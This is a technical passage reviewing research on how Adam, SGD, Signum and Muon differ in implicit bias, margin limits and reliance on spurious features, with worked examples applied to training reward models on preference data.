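Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*, proved that Adam with a positive stability constant $\varepsilon$ reaches the maximum $\ell_2$ margin, as gradient descent does. Zhang and colleagues later set $\varepsilon$ to zero in an otherwise nearly identical setting and proved that Adam reaches the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin instead.

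Once Adam's running averages track the current gradient, one parameter moves by about

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-4}$ gives a step of 0.9999$\eta$, a gradient of $10^{-8}$ gives 0.5$\eta$, and a gradient of $10^{-10}$ gives about 0.01$\eta$. When gradients are far below $\varepsilon$, the divisor is practically constant and Adam becomes gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta/\varepsilon$. On separable data, every gradient eventually shrinks that far. Wang and colleagues also showed that adding momentum to gradient descent doesn't change its limit, which suggests that Adam behaves differently because of the division rather than the averaging of gradients.

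If the feature differences are of order one, the gradient shrinks like $e^{-\Delta}$ as the score gaps grow. It therefore falls to an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ only when even the worst-ranked pairs have a gap of about 18.4, at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives the preferred response a 99.999999% chance of winning. The $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-20}$ in DeepSeek-V4's recipe would require a gap of 46. Two programs with the same nominal $\varepsilon$ can also behave differently, depending on where they add it. PyTorch adds it outside the square root, while Wang and colleagues put it inside, where a value of $10^{-8}$ takes over at gradients near $10^{-4}$, or a gap of only 9.2.

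### The weights turn long after the updates

Fan and Szepesvári worked out what happens between the two limits. They let the learning rate fall as $\eta_0(t+1)^{-a}$ and found that, for $1/3<a<1$, Adam's updates become gradient-like after

$$\Theta\big((\log 1/\varepsilon)^{1/(1-a)}\big)$$

steps, where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors". For $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ and $a=1/2$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is 18.4 and its square is about 339. The constant that multiplies 339 can be enormous. To leading order, the learning rates must add up to $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin the data allow. The first $t$ learning rates add up to about $2\eta_0\sqrt t$, so the constant is roughly $1/(2\eta_0\gamma)^2$. With $\eta_0=0.001$ and a margin of 1, the change comes after 85 million steps. With a margin of 100, which data with many useful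 features can provide, it comes after about 8,500.

Even then, the model's ranking of new responses hardly changes. By this time the sign-like steps have built a weight vector with length proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and changing its direction substantially requires moving it a comparable distance. Let $V$ be the sum of the learning rates since the updates changed character. The gradient is now about $\varepsilon/(1+V)$, so each step has a length of about $\eta/(1+V)$, and the total distance travelled is about $\log(1+V)$. For that distance to reach $c\log(1/\varepsilon)$, $V$ must reach $\varepsilon^{-c}$. With $a=1/2$, $V$ grows like $\sqrt t$, so the wait is about $\varepsilon^{-2c}$ steps. At the default $\varepsilon$, this is $10^8$ steps if $c$ is one half and $10^{16}$ if $c$ is 1, ignoring constant factors. Fan and Szepesvári prove that the time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$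 but do not specify the exponent. When the learning rate falls as $1/t$, the time is exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

They tested this on eight synthetic data sets, each with 64 points in 128 dimensions. With the smallest stability constant, $10^{-11}$, 83% of the gap in $\ell_2$ margin between the best $\ell_\infty$ solution and the $\ell_2$ optimum remained even when Adam's update differed from a rescaled gradient step by only 6%.

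A second experiment trained a two-layer network on 100 images of handwritten threes and sixes. The network classified all of them correctly within about eight steps. With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the updates became gradient-like after a median of 2,970 steps. After 100,000 steps, the median run had moved only 30% of the way from the $\ell_2$ margin reached by sign descent to the one reached by gradient descent. With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the updates became gradient-like after 1,106 steps, but only three of the eight runs got more than halfway and stayed there. Nobody can compute the exact maximum margin for such a network, so these percentages depend on the margins the comparison runs had reached when they stopped.

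The long delay explains why Zhang and colleagues still saw the $\ell_\infty$ solution after a million steps with $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$. Because of this delay, accuracy on the training comparisons reaches 100% long before the weights change, so it can't be used to predict the change. Fan and Szepesvári note that this late change can improve or worsen performance on new data, depending on the distribution.

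At its default value, $\varepsilon$ is unlikely to affect a reward model much. A gradient of norm 1 spread evenly over 7 billion parameters gives each of them about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, roughly a thousand times the default. Raising $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-3}$ would put most parameters in the gradient-like regime from the first step. This would be a convenient way to test the optimiser's effect on reward hacking, because it moves training from Adam towards gradient descent with momentum and only the learning rate would need retuning.

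### Gradient noise shrinks Adam's steps

Developers compute each gradient from a small batch of comparisons, so it varies from step to step. Suppose one parameter's gradient has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ across batches. Adam's average of gradients then has mean $\mu$. But its average of squared gradients settles near the mean of $g^2$, which is $\mu^2+s^2$. If the second average has a long memory and barely fluctuates, the average step is about

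$$\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2+s^2}}.$$

Without noise, Adam moves each parameter a full step of $\eta$ in the direction of $\mu$, as sign descent does. If the noise $s$ is ten times the mean, the step shrinks to about a tenth of $\eta$. If noise dominates and is equally large in every parameter, the steps become proportional to $\mu$, as they are under SGD. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) describes the same extra variance term in the divisor. Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent comparisons divides $s^2$ by $B$, so larger batches bring Adam closer to sign descent.

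At the start of training, when all the weights of a linear reward model are zero, the gradient from each comparison is $-z/2$, where $z$ is again the feature difference. Suppose a feature differs by the same amount $d$ in every comparison and favours the preferred response in a fraction $q$ of them. The mean of $z$ is then $(2q-1)d$, and the mean of its square is $d^2$. With one comparison per step, the formula shows that Adam moves the weight by $(2q-1)\eta$ on average, whatever the value of $d$. If the feature differs in only a share $p$ of the comparisons, the average step becomes $\sqrt p\,(2q-1)\eta$.

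The table applies this to three features with $d=1$. The gradient-descent column gives the mean of $z$, which gradient descent's steps are proportional to. The Adam columns give the average step as a multiple of $\eta$.

| Feature | Gradient descent | Adam, batch of 1 | Adam, batch of 64 | Adam, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differs in every pair, right in 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Differs in every pair, right in 55% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 1 |
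| Differs in 1% of pairs, always right | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 1 |

Under full-batch Adam, a feature's reliability doesn't matter as long as the feature is right more often than wrong. With a batch of one, reliability matters as much as it does under gradient descent, and a feature's frequency counts only through its square root. Suppose length favours the preferred response in 80% of pairs, and a faint sign of correctness does in 55%. With one comparison per step, Adam at first moves the length weight six times as far as the correctness weight; with batches of 64, only 1.6 times as far. Larger batches would then reduce the reward model's reliance on length, but they would increase it if length were the 55% feature and correctness the 80% one. An experiment that compares optimisers at a single batch size therefore can't establish a general difference between them.

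### Training on one comparison at a time

The formula describes a moment in training. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied where the noise leads in the long run. They analysed Adam with $\varepsilon=0$ and one example per step, taken in a fixed cycle. When Adam's average of squared gradients has a long memory, the change over one pass through the data is approximately proportional to

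$$\frac{\nabla L}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\nabla L_i)^2}},$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and the squares and division apply to each coordinate separately. Full-batch Adam would have the square of the total gradient in the divisor. Here the divisor contains the squares of the individual gradients, which don't cancel when examples pull in opposite directions.

On some data this removes per-coordinate normalisation. One of Baek and colleagues' data sets consists of the points $(1,1,1,1)$, $(2,2,2,-2)$, $(3,3,-3,-3)$ and $(4,-4,4,-4)$. All features of each point have the same absolute value, so every coordinate has the same divisor. For data of this type, they proved that one-example Adam reaches the maximum $\ell_2$ margin if the loss tends to zero and the learning rate decays quickly enough. Full-batch Adam reached the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin on the same points.

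One-example Adam can also go to the $\ell_\infty$ solution, as it did when each of the four points had one large feature of its own and small values elsewhere. On ten random points in 50 dimensions it went to neither solution, though it finished nearer the $\ell_2$ one. In the general theory, its limit is the solution with the largest margin under a norm that depends on the data. On the same ten points, increasing the batch size from one to two, five and then all ten brought Adam steadily closer to the $\ell_\infty$ solution. Shortening the memory of the squared-gradient average also changed the result, but changing the memory of the gradient average made no difference as long as the squared-gradient memory was long.

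SGD keeps its $\ell_2$ limit at every batch size, a result that Baek and colleagues credit to earlier work. On data like the ten random points, small batches therefore make Adam more like SGD. Baek and colleagues also proved that Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients, keeps the $\ell_\infty$ preference at any batch size. The averaging lets noise cancel before the sign step discards the gradients' sizes.

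This guarantee requires the momentum parameter, which sets the length of Signum's memory, to be close enough to 1. For a data set split into 1,000 batches, the proof requires a value within about $2.5\times10^{-7}$ of 1, which gives a memory of about four million steps, or 4,000 passes through the data. In practice, a shorter memory is enough on tiny problems, and a momentum of 0.99 worked for the ten random points at every batch size. But the experiments confirm that smaller batches need a longer memory. In a single pass over a large preference data set, Signum with a momentum of 0.99 averages over only about the last hundred batches, so its steps still contain much of the noise.

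### Weight decay sets a limit that short runs never reach

Weight decay stops the weights from growing without limit. Xie and Li proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point (a constrained stationary point) of the loss, under the constraint that no weight exceeds $1/\omega$ in absolute value, where $\omega$ is the decay rate. If the loss is convex, as it is for a linear reward model, this point is the constrained minimum. The proof assumes that the learning rate never rises, that its sum over all steps is infinite, and that the average of squared gradients has at least as long a memory as the average of gradients.

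The bound holds because a step adds at most about $\eta$ to a weight $w$ while decay removes $\eta\omega|w|$, and the two are equal at $|w|=1/\omega$. In the example with comparisons $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,0,1)$, larger weights always lower the loss, so all three weights go to $1/\omega$ and AdamW ends in the direction $(1,1,1)$, as sign descent does. More generally, when $\omega$ is small, the smallest score gap dominates the loss, so the constrained minimum is close to the maximum $\ell_\infty$-margin solution.

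Plain Adam implements weight decay as an $\ell_2$ penalty in the loss, so any point it converges to is a stationary point of the penalised loss. For a linear reward model, this is the same minimum that gradient descent finds with the same penalty, and as the penalty shrinks, its direction approaches the one that maximises the $\ell_2$ margin. How a program implements weight decay can therefore determine which margin a long run maximises.

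Xie and Li checked the bound by training a small transformer on full batches for 12,800 passes, with weight decay $\omega$ set to 1 and 2. The largest weight settled within $1/\omega$ when Adam's two memory settings were equal, and also when they were 0.9 and 0.95. It did not settle within the bound with the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. The bound requires $\eta\omega$ to be small compared with one minus the second setting, and in that run it was larger. Xie and Li also think weights are unlikely to reach the bound when gradients are very noisy, because the extra variance in Adam's divisor shortens the steps.

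Suppose a short fine-tuning run has a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 1,000 steps. If every step has its full size and the same sign, a weight moves by about 0.01. (With the default settings, a bound that Fan and Szepesvári use allows a single step of up to $10\eta$, but the average over a long run is at most about $\eta$.) A decay rate of 0.1 shrinks a weight by 0.1% over the run, and would take about a million steps to matter. The limit of $1/\omega=10$ is irrelevant to a weight that can move only about 0.01 from its starting value.

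Such a run can still fit the comparisons. Suppose the reward head takes 4,096 activations as input and two responses differ by 0.1 on each. Changing every weight by 0.01 in the direction that favours the preferred response widens the score gap by 4.1, which lowers the loss on that pair from 0.69 to about 0.02. Training can therefore look finished while the weights still mostly reflect the first steps.

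Gradient descent approaches its theoretical limit more slowly than Adam. Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam's $\ell_\infty$ margin approaches its maximum at a polynomial rate, for instance $t^{-1/4}$ when the learning rate falls as $t^{-1/2}$. The corresponding rate for gradient descent is $\log\log t/\log t$.

The earlier example with a hundred copies of $(2,1,0)$ and one of $(2,0,1)$ shows how slow that can be. Features 2 and 3 have equal weight in the limit, but with the logistic loss, feature 2 still has twice the weight of feature 3 when the smaller score gap reaches about 60. Reaching that gap at a learning rate of 1 takes on the order of $10^{27}$ steps, so the common comparison dominates in any practical run. The first-step calculations in the table above are therefore a better guide to a briefly trained reward model than the margin theorems.

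### When the raters disagree

If a developer goes through the comparisons only once, training never reaches the regime of tiny gradients. Each comparison is new to the reward model when the model trains on it, so the model misranks about as many pairs as it would on held-out data. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest summarisation models misranked about 29% of held-out pairs. The gradient of every misranked pair contains a factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ above one half, which is more than fifty million times the default $\varepsilon$.

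More passes through the data do not necessarily help. Raters may contradict each other so much that any change of weights that widens some score gaps narrows others. A linear reward model's loss then reaches its minimum at finite weights, and margins do not determine the final model. If the minimum is unique, all optimisers share it, and the choice of optimiser matters only if training stops before the minimum.

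Suppose raters compare pairs of responses and judge only quality. The reward model has one activation for quality, which differs by 0.1 between the two responses, and another for length, which differs by 1. Raters choose the better response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 20 on quality. The better response is also the longer one in 90% of the pairs. With enough comparisons, the loss has its only minimum at a weight of 20 on quality and 0 on length, so a fully trained reward model would give a policy no reason to pad its answers.

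After one step of gradient descent from zero, length contributes 80 times as much to a typical score gap as quality does. After one step of full-batch Adam, it contributes ten times as much. When each batch is a single comparison, Adam's average step gives a ratio of eight. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 1, gradient descent has weights of about 1.3 on length and 1.5 on quality. A policy gains 1.3 points from this model by making its answer one unit longer, but only 0.15 points from a typical improvement in quality. The length weight takes several thousand more steps to fall below 0.1. Sign descent needs about 2,000 steps to bring the quality weight to 20 at a learning rate of 0.01, and would need two million at $10^{-5}$.

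Stopping early thus leaves a reward for length that further training would have removed, and the optimiser and learning rate determine its size. But if raters wanted the strong feature and the faint one were spurious, stopping gradient descent early would keep the spurious feature's influence small. More training does not always help, because a flexible network may also start to fit the raters' mistakes.

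The optimiser can matter even at the minimum if the data contain redundant features. Suppose two activations always differ between responses in the proportion 1 to 10, and raters prefer the response with the higher values 80% of the time. The comparisons then determine only the sum $w_1+10w_2$, which equals $\log 4\approx1.39$ at the minimum. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches weights of about 0.014 and 0.137, while Adam reaches about 0.126 on both. The two models assign identical probabilities to every comparison in the data. But if a policy finds a way to raise only the first activation, its reward rises about nine times as much under Adam's model as under gradient descent's.

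## Which features neural networks learn under SGD, Adam and Muon

A linear reward model has fixed features, and training sets only their weights. When developers train the whole network, the features change too and the loss is no longer convex. The optimiser can then affect which properties of a response the network represents, as well as how much the score depends on each. The theorems for this case are weaker than those for linear models, and most of the evidence comes from small experiments.

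### Margins in homogeneous networks

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin theorems to nonlinear networks that are smooth and homogeneous. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters $\theta$ by any $\alpha > 0$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. A plain network with $L$ layers and no bias terms is homogeneous if its activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU itself, because its slope jumps at zero, but allows its square.

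If a reward model's score is smooth and homogeneous, then so is the score gap $\Delta$ between two responses, and the theorem applies to the Bradley-Terry loss. The margin becomes

$$\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i \Delta_i(\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

As in the linear case, the norm depends on the optimiser. It is the $\ell_2$ norm for gradient descent with momentum, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm for Signum and for Adam without its stability constant. For Muon with an exact decomposition, it is the largest singular value across all weight matrices. Developers often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for everything else, as in DeepSeek-V4, and this combination has its own hybrid norm.

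The proof treats training as a continuous flow on a fixed data set and assumes that the parameters settle into a direction that ranks every example correctly. For a network with $L$ layers, it also assumes that the learning rate falls faster than $t^{1/L-1}$ ($t^{-1/2}$ for two layers, $t^{-0.9}$ for ten) while its total over training stays infinite. The theorem does not cover transformers, because their residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which breaks homogeneity.

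Even where it applies, the theorem is weaker than its linear counterpart, because the limit is only a KKT (stationary) point of the margin problem. In a linear model every such point has the largest margin, but a network can have several, with different margins and different features. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues describe a classification task in which a straight boundary and a bent one both satisfy the KKT conditions, under either the $\ell_2$ or the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The margin theory therefore isn't enough to predict which boundary either optimiser will reach, so they followed the neurons from the start of training.

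### Why gradient descent draws a straight line

In one version of their task, the negative points cluster around $(-0.375, 0)$, while the positive points form two clusters, around $(0.225, 0.3)$ and $(0.225, -0.3)$. Each cluster has a spread of 0.1 in each direction. The sign of the first coordinate alone classifies about 99.4% of points correctly. The second coordinate also helps, because a value far from zero in either direction suggests a positive point. Using both coordinates gives a bent boundary close to $2x_1+|x_2|=0$, with an error rate about a tenth as large.

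The network is

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_k\max(0,\,w_k\cdot x),$$

where each term is a neuron. The output weights $a_k$ stay at 1 or −1 and training changes only the vectors $w_k$. A point affects a neuron's gradient only if it activates the neuron, which means $w_k\cdot x>0$.

Nearly all points in the upper positive cluster activate a neuron with $a_k=1$ that points along $(1,1)$, and they push it up and to the right. About 30% of the points in the lower positive cluster also activate it, and they push it down and to the right. The rightward pushes add up while the vertical ones partly cancel. With these numbers, Vasudeva and colleagues' gradient formula gives an update proportional to $(0.32, 0.23)$. Gradient descent moves the neuron in that direction, which turns it toward the horizontal axis. More of the lower cluster then activates it, the vertical pushes cancel further, and the neuron keeps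 turning. Sign descent keeps only the sign of each component, so its update is proportional to $(1,1)$ and the neuron stays on the diagonal.

Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps provably aligns every neuron with $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, so the network's output depends only on $x_1$ and the boundary is straight. Under sign descent, the neurons with $a_k=1$ end up along $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, depending on which side they started on. For those with $a_k=-1$, the vertical step changes sign every time, so they end up along $(-1,0)$. If the two kinds of neuron are balanced in number, their outputs near the boundary add up to a multiple of $3x_1+|x_2|$, and the network uses both coordinates.

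These proofs assume unlimited data, a linear loss instead of the logistic one, and clusters that are far enough apart. The sign descent proof also assumes small starting weights. Vasudeva and colleagues analysed Adam with long memory only in a simpler case, where each cluster shrinks to a point. The contrast is milder in that case. With clusters in the same positions, about 15% of neurons use the second coordinate under gradient descent, compared with 30% under Adam or sign descent.

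The effect on accuracy is also small. In a run with 5,000 points and the logistic loss, Adam was 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent. Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 than with the full data set, though still more bent than SGD's. This agrees with the calculation for linear models, in which gradient noise makes Adam behave more like SGD.

### Tests with spurious features

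Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to learn the dominant or simplest predictive feature first and others late or never. This bias is most harmful when that feature is spurious. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this with MNIST digits, adding a red patch to every 0 and a green patch to every 1 and 2. They trained a two-layer network to tell the two groups apart until the loss reached 0.005, then swapped the colours. After the swap, the network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the images correctly, while the one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly.

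Four larger tests used standard data sets in which a simpler, spurious feature often, but not always, accompanies the label. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where it does worst, such as landbirds photographed over water. The spreads in the table are over four runs.

| Data set | Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
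|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water bird | Background | 71.95 ± 0.94 | 73.44 ± 2.57 | 85.74 | 86.33 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 67.64 ± 3.09 | 68.19 ± 2.66 | 93.73 | 94.10 |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another | Negation words | 54.38 ± 1.59 | 67.21 ± 1.93 | 80.17 | 81.78 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of gender, race or religion | 43.72 ± 4.22 | 69.64 ± 2.18 | 72.99 | 83.71 |

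On the two image sets, Adam's advantage is smaller than the spread of its own runs. The two text sets are more relevant to reward models, because the researchers used them to fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model. The CivilComments result is hard to interpret, since SGD's average accuracy is also almost 11 points lower and its network may have learned less of everything. MultiNLI is better evidence, because SGD comes within two points of Adam on average but falls 13 points behind on the worst group. However, the researchers tried two learning rates for Adam on the text sets and only one for SGD.

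Experiments on the Dominoes data set show that a network can learn a feature but make little use of it. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determines the label, and the digit agrees with it 95% of the time. On the worst group, a standard image network scored 0.8% when trained with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks relied mostly on the digit. Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for the SGD network and 84.7% for the Adam network. Both networks had learned to recognise vehicles, the Adam network better than the SGD one, but their original last layers gave the digit too much weight. If reward models behave in the same way, retraining the last layer on balanced comparisons could remove much of a spurious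 preference.

A synthetic task also shows when each feature appears. The label was a complicated function of eight binary inputs (the core function), and a ninth, spurious input agreed with the label 90% of the time. The researchers searched over learning rates for both optimisers in this experiment. At comparable training loss, a last layer retrained to recover the core function reached a correlation of 0.87 with it in Adam's network and 0.51 in SGD's. The gap depended on the initial weights, and with PyTorch's default initialisation the correlations were 0.84 for Adam and 0.75 for SGD. Under both optimisers, the spurious input influenced the network early in training. This influence then faded in Adam's runs as the network learned the core function, but much of it remained in SGD's. A short reward-model run with Adam could therefore end before the influence of spurious features fades.

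### One component at a time, or all together

Dragutinović and colleagues give an account in which simplicity is a matter of timing. They start from a linear network with two layers trained under a squared loss. The relationship between inputs and outputs splits into separate components, each with a strength $s$. The network represents a component as a product $uv$, with one factor in each layer. Under gradient descent, the first factor changes at the rate

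$$\dot u = v\,(s-uv),$$

and the second likewise with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. If both factors start near zero, both rates are tiny, and the component hardly grows for a time proportional to $1/s$. Then it rises quickly. Strong components therefore finish before weak ones have begun.

Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1, and the network starts with 0.0001 of each. When gradient descent has learned half of the strong component, it has learned only 0.0014 of the weak one. Spectral descent, the simplified Muon without momentum, increases both factors at a constant rate whatever the strength, so that

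$$uv = \min(t^2, s)$$

if the factors start from zero. At time 1 both components have reached 1, and the weak one is complete. The strong one finishes at time 2. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this part of the theory to earlier work. They add a similar result for a simplified form of attention, in which gradient descent learns one attention head after another while spectral descent learns all of them at once.

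Muon gains speed this way, but learning in sequence can help a network generalise. In one experiment, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared a hidden layer. All 49 possible pairings followed the same rule, but training covered only 14 of them. SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairings perfectly, but only SGD's network got the other pairings right. A solution that serves many pairings receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than solutions that serve only one. Spectral descent removes this advantage because it discards the strengths.

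By analogy, gradient descent might favour a general notion of correctness in a reward model over separate cues for each topic, because comparisons on every topic would strengthen the general notion. But the same effect would also strengthen length as a cue, because every response has a length.

A second experiment trained small transformers to continue sequences that run around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps, then tested them on a step size absent from training. The transformer trained with SGD handled the new step size nearly as well as a familiar one, but those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did not. SGD's success disappeared when the researchers replaced the squared loss with cross-entropy, the kind of loss reward models use, or added either layer normalisation or the feed-forward layers found in ordinary transformers. This makes the result a poor guide to reward models, which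 have all three.

### The better optimiser changes with the strength of the spurious feature

Vasudeva and colleagues expected Adam to resist spurious correlations better than SGD across all data sets. Dragutinović and colleagues produced a counterexample, again with MNIST. They lit one extra pixel in each training image, in a position that revealed the digit. A network could classify the training images perfectly from either the digit or the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network with each optimiser at its best learning rate, using the full version of Muon. They then tested the networks on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

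For much of training, SGD's network did as well without the pixel as with it, so it was relying on the digit. Muon's network began to depend on the pixel earlier. At the end, when the two features disagreed, SGD's network followed the digit more often and Muon's followed the pixel more often. Extending training to 100 passes did not change SGD's preference. A simple classifier could read both features perfectly from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks represented both features, and the optimiser changed how much each feature influenced the output.

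SGD did better while the pixel was faint, but Muon overtook it as the researchers made the pixel brighter. The same reversal occurred when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel. In those tests, a bright pixel also harmed SGD more than Adam.

A worked example shows why, and it uses the loss of a reward model. Suppose one feature differs by 1 between the preferred and the rejected response in every comparison, and another by 0.5. In a two-layer model, let the weight $w_i$ on each feature be a product of two parameters that start out equal. Under gradient descent, the weight grows at the rate

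$$\dot w_i = 2\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,a_i\,w_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the feature difference. Because the rate is proportional to the weight itself, growth is exponential, and a feature that grows twice as fast soon dominates. The table shows how much each feature contributes when the score gap reaches 4.

| Model and optimiser | Strong feature | Faint feature |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, gradient descent, weights start at 0 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
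| Two layers, gradient descent, weights start at 0.0001 | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| Two layers, gradient descent, weights start at 0.1 | 3.70 | 0.30 |
| Two layers, sign descent | 2.67 | 1.33 |

A second layer makes gradient descent's preference for the strong feature much more extreme. The preference also persists, because at a score gap of 4 the factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ has fallen to 0.018, which leaves the faint feature little gradient to catch up. Gradient descent therefore almost ignores the faint feature, whether that is the spurious one or what the raters wanted, while sign descent gives both a substantial share. Which optimiser relies less on the spurious feature thus depends on which feature is faint, as in the linear example with quality and length, though the effect was weaker there.

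This accounts for most of the apparent conflict between the two papers. In the tests by Vasudeva and colleagues, the spurious feature was easy to learn and the core feature hard, as with the digits and vehicles in Dominoes. When the spurious feature is a faint pixel, it is the weaker of the two, even though a person might call a single pixel simpler. Strength here means how quickly a feature reduces the loss in a particular network, so nobody can judge it from a description of the feature alone. Vasudeva and colleagues note that a bias towards simple features can help on familiar data, and say they do not advocate one optimiser for every task.

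The third row of the table matters for fine-tuning. Dragutinović and colleagues started their network from very small random weights. A pretrained network already represents many features, so fine-tuning it is more like starting at 0.1 than at 0.0001. From 0.1, the strong feature contributes about 12 times as much as the faint one, compared with 400 times from 0.0001. Gradient descent's bias is therefore probably weaker in a reward model built on a pretrained network than in one trained from scratch.

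### Adam and Muon are not interchangeable

The evidence on Adam and Muon comes from different studies. Vasudeva and colleagues proved their main result for sign descent and ran their experiments with Adam, but did not test Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues proved theirs for spectral descent and used Muon in most experiments, adding Adam as a comparison. They say Adam's behaviour is hard to derive because its entrywise division need not keep the components separate. Sign descent and spectral descent take identical steps in a network whose layers are diagonal matrices, but can differ greatly outside such special cases.

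Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, analyse a problem in which they do. A linear classifier has to recognise many classes that fall into groups, as breeds of dog belong to the group of dogs. Each input has a component of size $a$ that it shares with its group and a component of size $b$, at least as large, that belongs to its class alone. With $n$ classes in each group, they compare how strongly the classifier's outputs separate the groups with how strongly they separate the classes inside a group. The ratio is

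$$\rho_{\text{Muon}}=\frac{\sqrt{a^2n+b^2}}{b}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}} = 1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

With 100 classes per group, $a=0.5$ and $b=1$, the ratio is about 5 for Muon and 51 for Adam, and it starts at 26 for gradient descent. Adam is therefore less balanced than gradient descent in this example, although it was more balanced on the clusters. The shared component makes many entries of the gradient point the same way. Adam gives each entry equal size, so these entries add up to a large update along one direction, which Muon avoids.

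From these ratios they proved that at any given training loss, Muon has a larger average margin than Adam, and a larger one than gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small. The margin is the difference between the correct class's score and the highest competing score. The analysis leaves out momentum, uses infinitesimal steps and lets the numbers of groups and classes go to infinity.

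The value of an even balance again depends on the task. It helps here because these classes can't be told apart without their individual components. If those components were accidental details of particular training examples, an even balance would make them easier to memorise.

### What Muon's robustness results measured

Ruan and colleagues also ran the largest experiments discussed here. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ViT-S, on ImageNet, and two language models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text. They gave each optimiser the same budget and tuned its learning rate separately. They left SGD, which trains language models poorly, out of the text comparison.

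The robustness tests added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital distortion to images, and typing errors to texts, with characters added, dropped, swapped or replaced by one from a neighbouring key. Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD was slightly ahead on blur and digital distortion for ResNet-18. In ViT-S, the margin measured by a probe on the final layer was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD.

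This kind of robustness differs from resistance to spurious features, which are easy to detect and point towards an answer that is sometimes wrong. Typing errors make a text harder to read but don't favour any particular answer. A model could therefore process misspelt words reliably and still score longer responses higher. In the pixel experiment, Muon's network represented the digit well but still based its prediction on the pixel.

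The results on transfer are more relevant to reward models, because developers build reward models by adapting pretrained networks. Ruan and colleagues kept each image network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its last hidden layer for four new tasks. The networks trained with Muon matched or beat the others on all four. They also fine-tuned the language models on three sets of instructions, always with Adam so that only the pretraining optimiser varied. The models pretrained with Muon predicted the new text better on all three sets.

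Networks trained with Muon also spread their hidden-layer activity over more independent directions, as measured by effective rank, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation among inputs. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, the effective rank was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. SGD's value is higher than Adam's, which fits poorly with a simple ranking in which Adam learns richer features than SGD. For the smaller language model, the values were 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

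A reward head trained on more varied features has more ways to detect a good answer, but also more ways to detect length or a confident tone. The transfer tests measured how much the features helped on a correctly labelled task. They did not check whether the adapted model relied on the intended features when other features predicted the label equally well.

### What would have to hold for preference data

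All of these experiments concern classification or language modelling. Their findings apply to reward models only if several further conditions hold, some of which developers could check.

The optimiser can affect which feature the network learns only if more than one feature predicts the labels. In the pixel experiment, both features predicted every label, so the network could fit the data using either. Preference data include some pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer won, so length and style don't predict every label. The optimiser has the most influence when these pairs are rare or training stops early.

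The raters' choices must also depend more reliably on the core feature than on the spurious one. In the benchmarks that Vasudeva and colleagues used, the core feature always determined the label, so a network that learned it could correct the errors caused by the spurious feature. Human raters disagree with one another and may prefer a longer answer to a better one. Length then predicts some choices that correctness cannot, and a network that learns more features will learn length more thoroughly. Changing the optimiser cannot recover what developers wanted if the labels are based on something else.

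Someone would also have to measure how strongly the pretrained network represents each feature. Length and formatting are easy to detect, which suggests they are strong features and that gradient descent would give them too much weight. But large language models may represent correctness clearly on topics they know well. The order of strength could then differ between easy and hard questions, so the same optimiser could help on one kind and harm on the other.

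Finally, these effects appear only if training changes the features enough. Fitting only the head rules them out, and fine-tuning with a small learning rate may nearly rule them out too.

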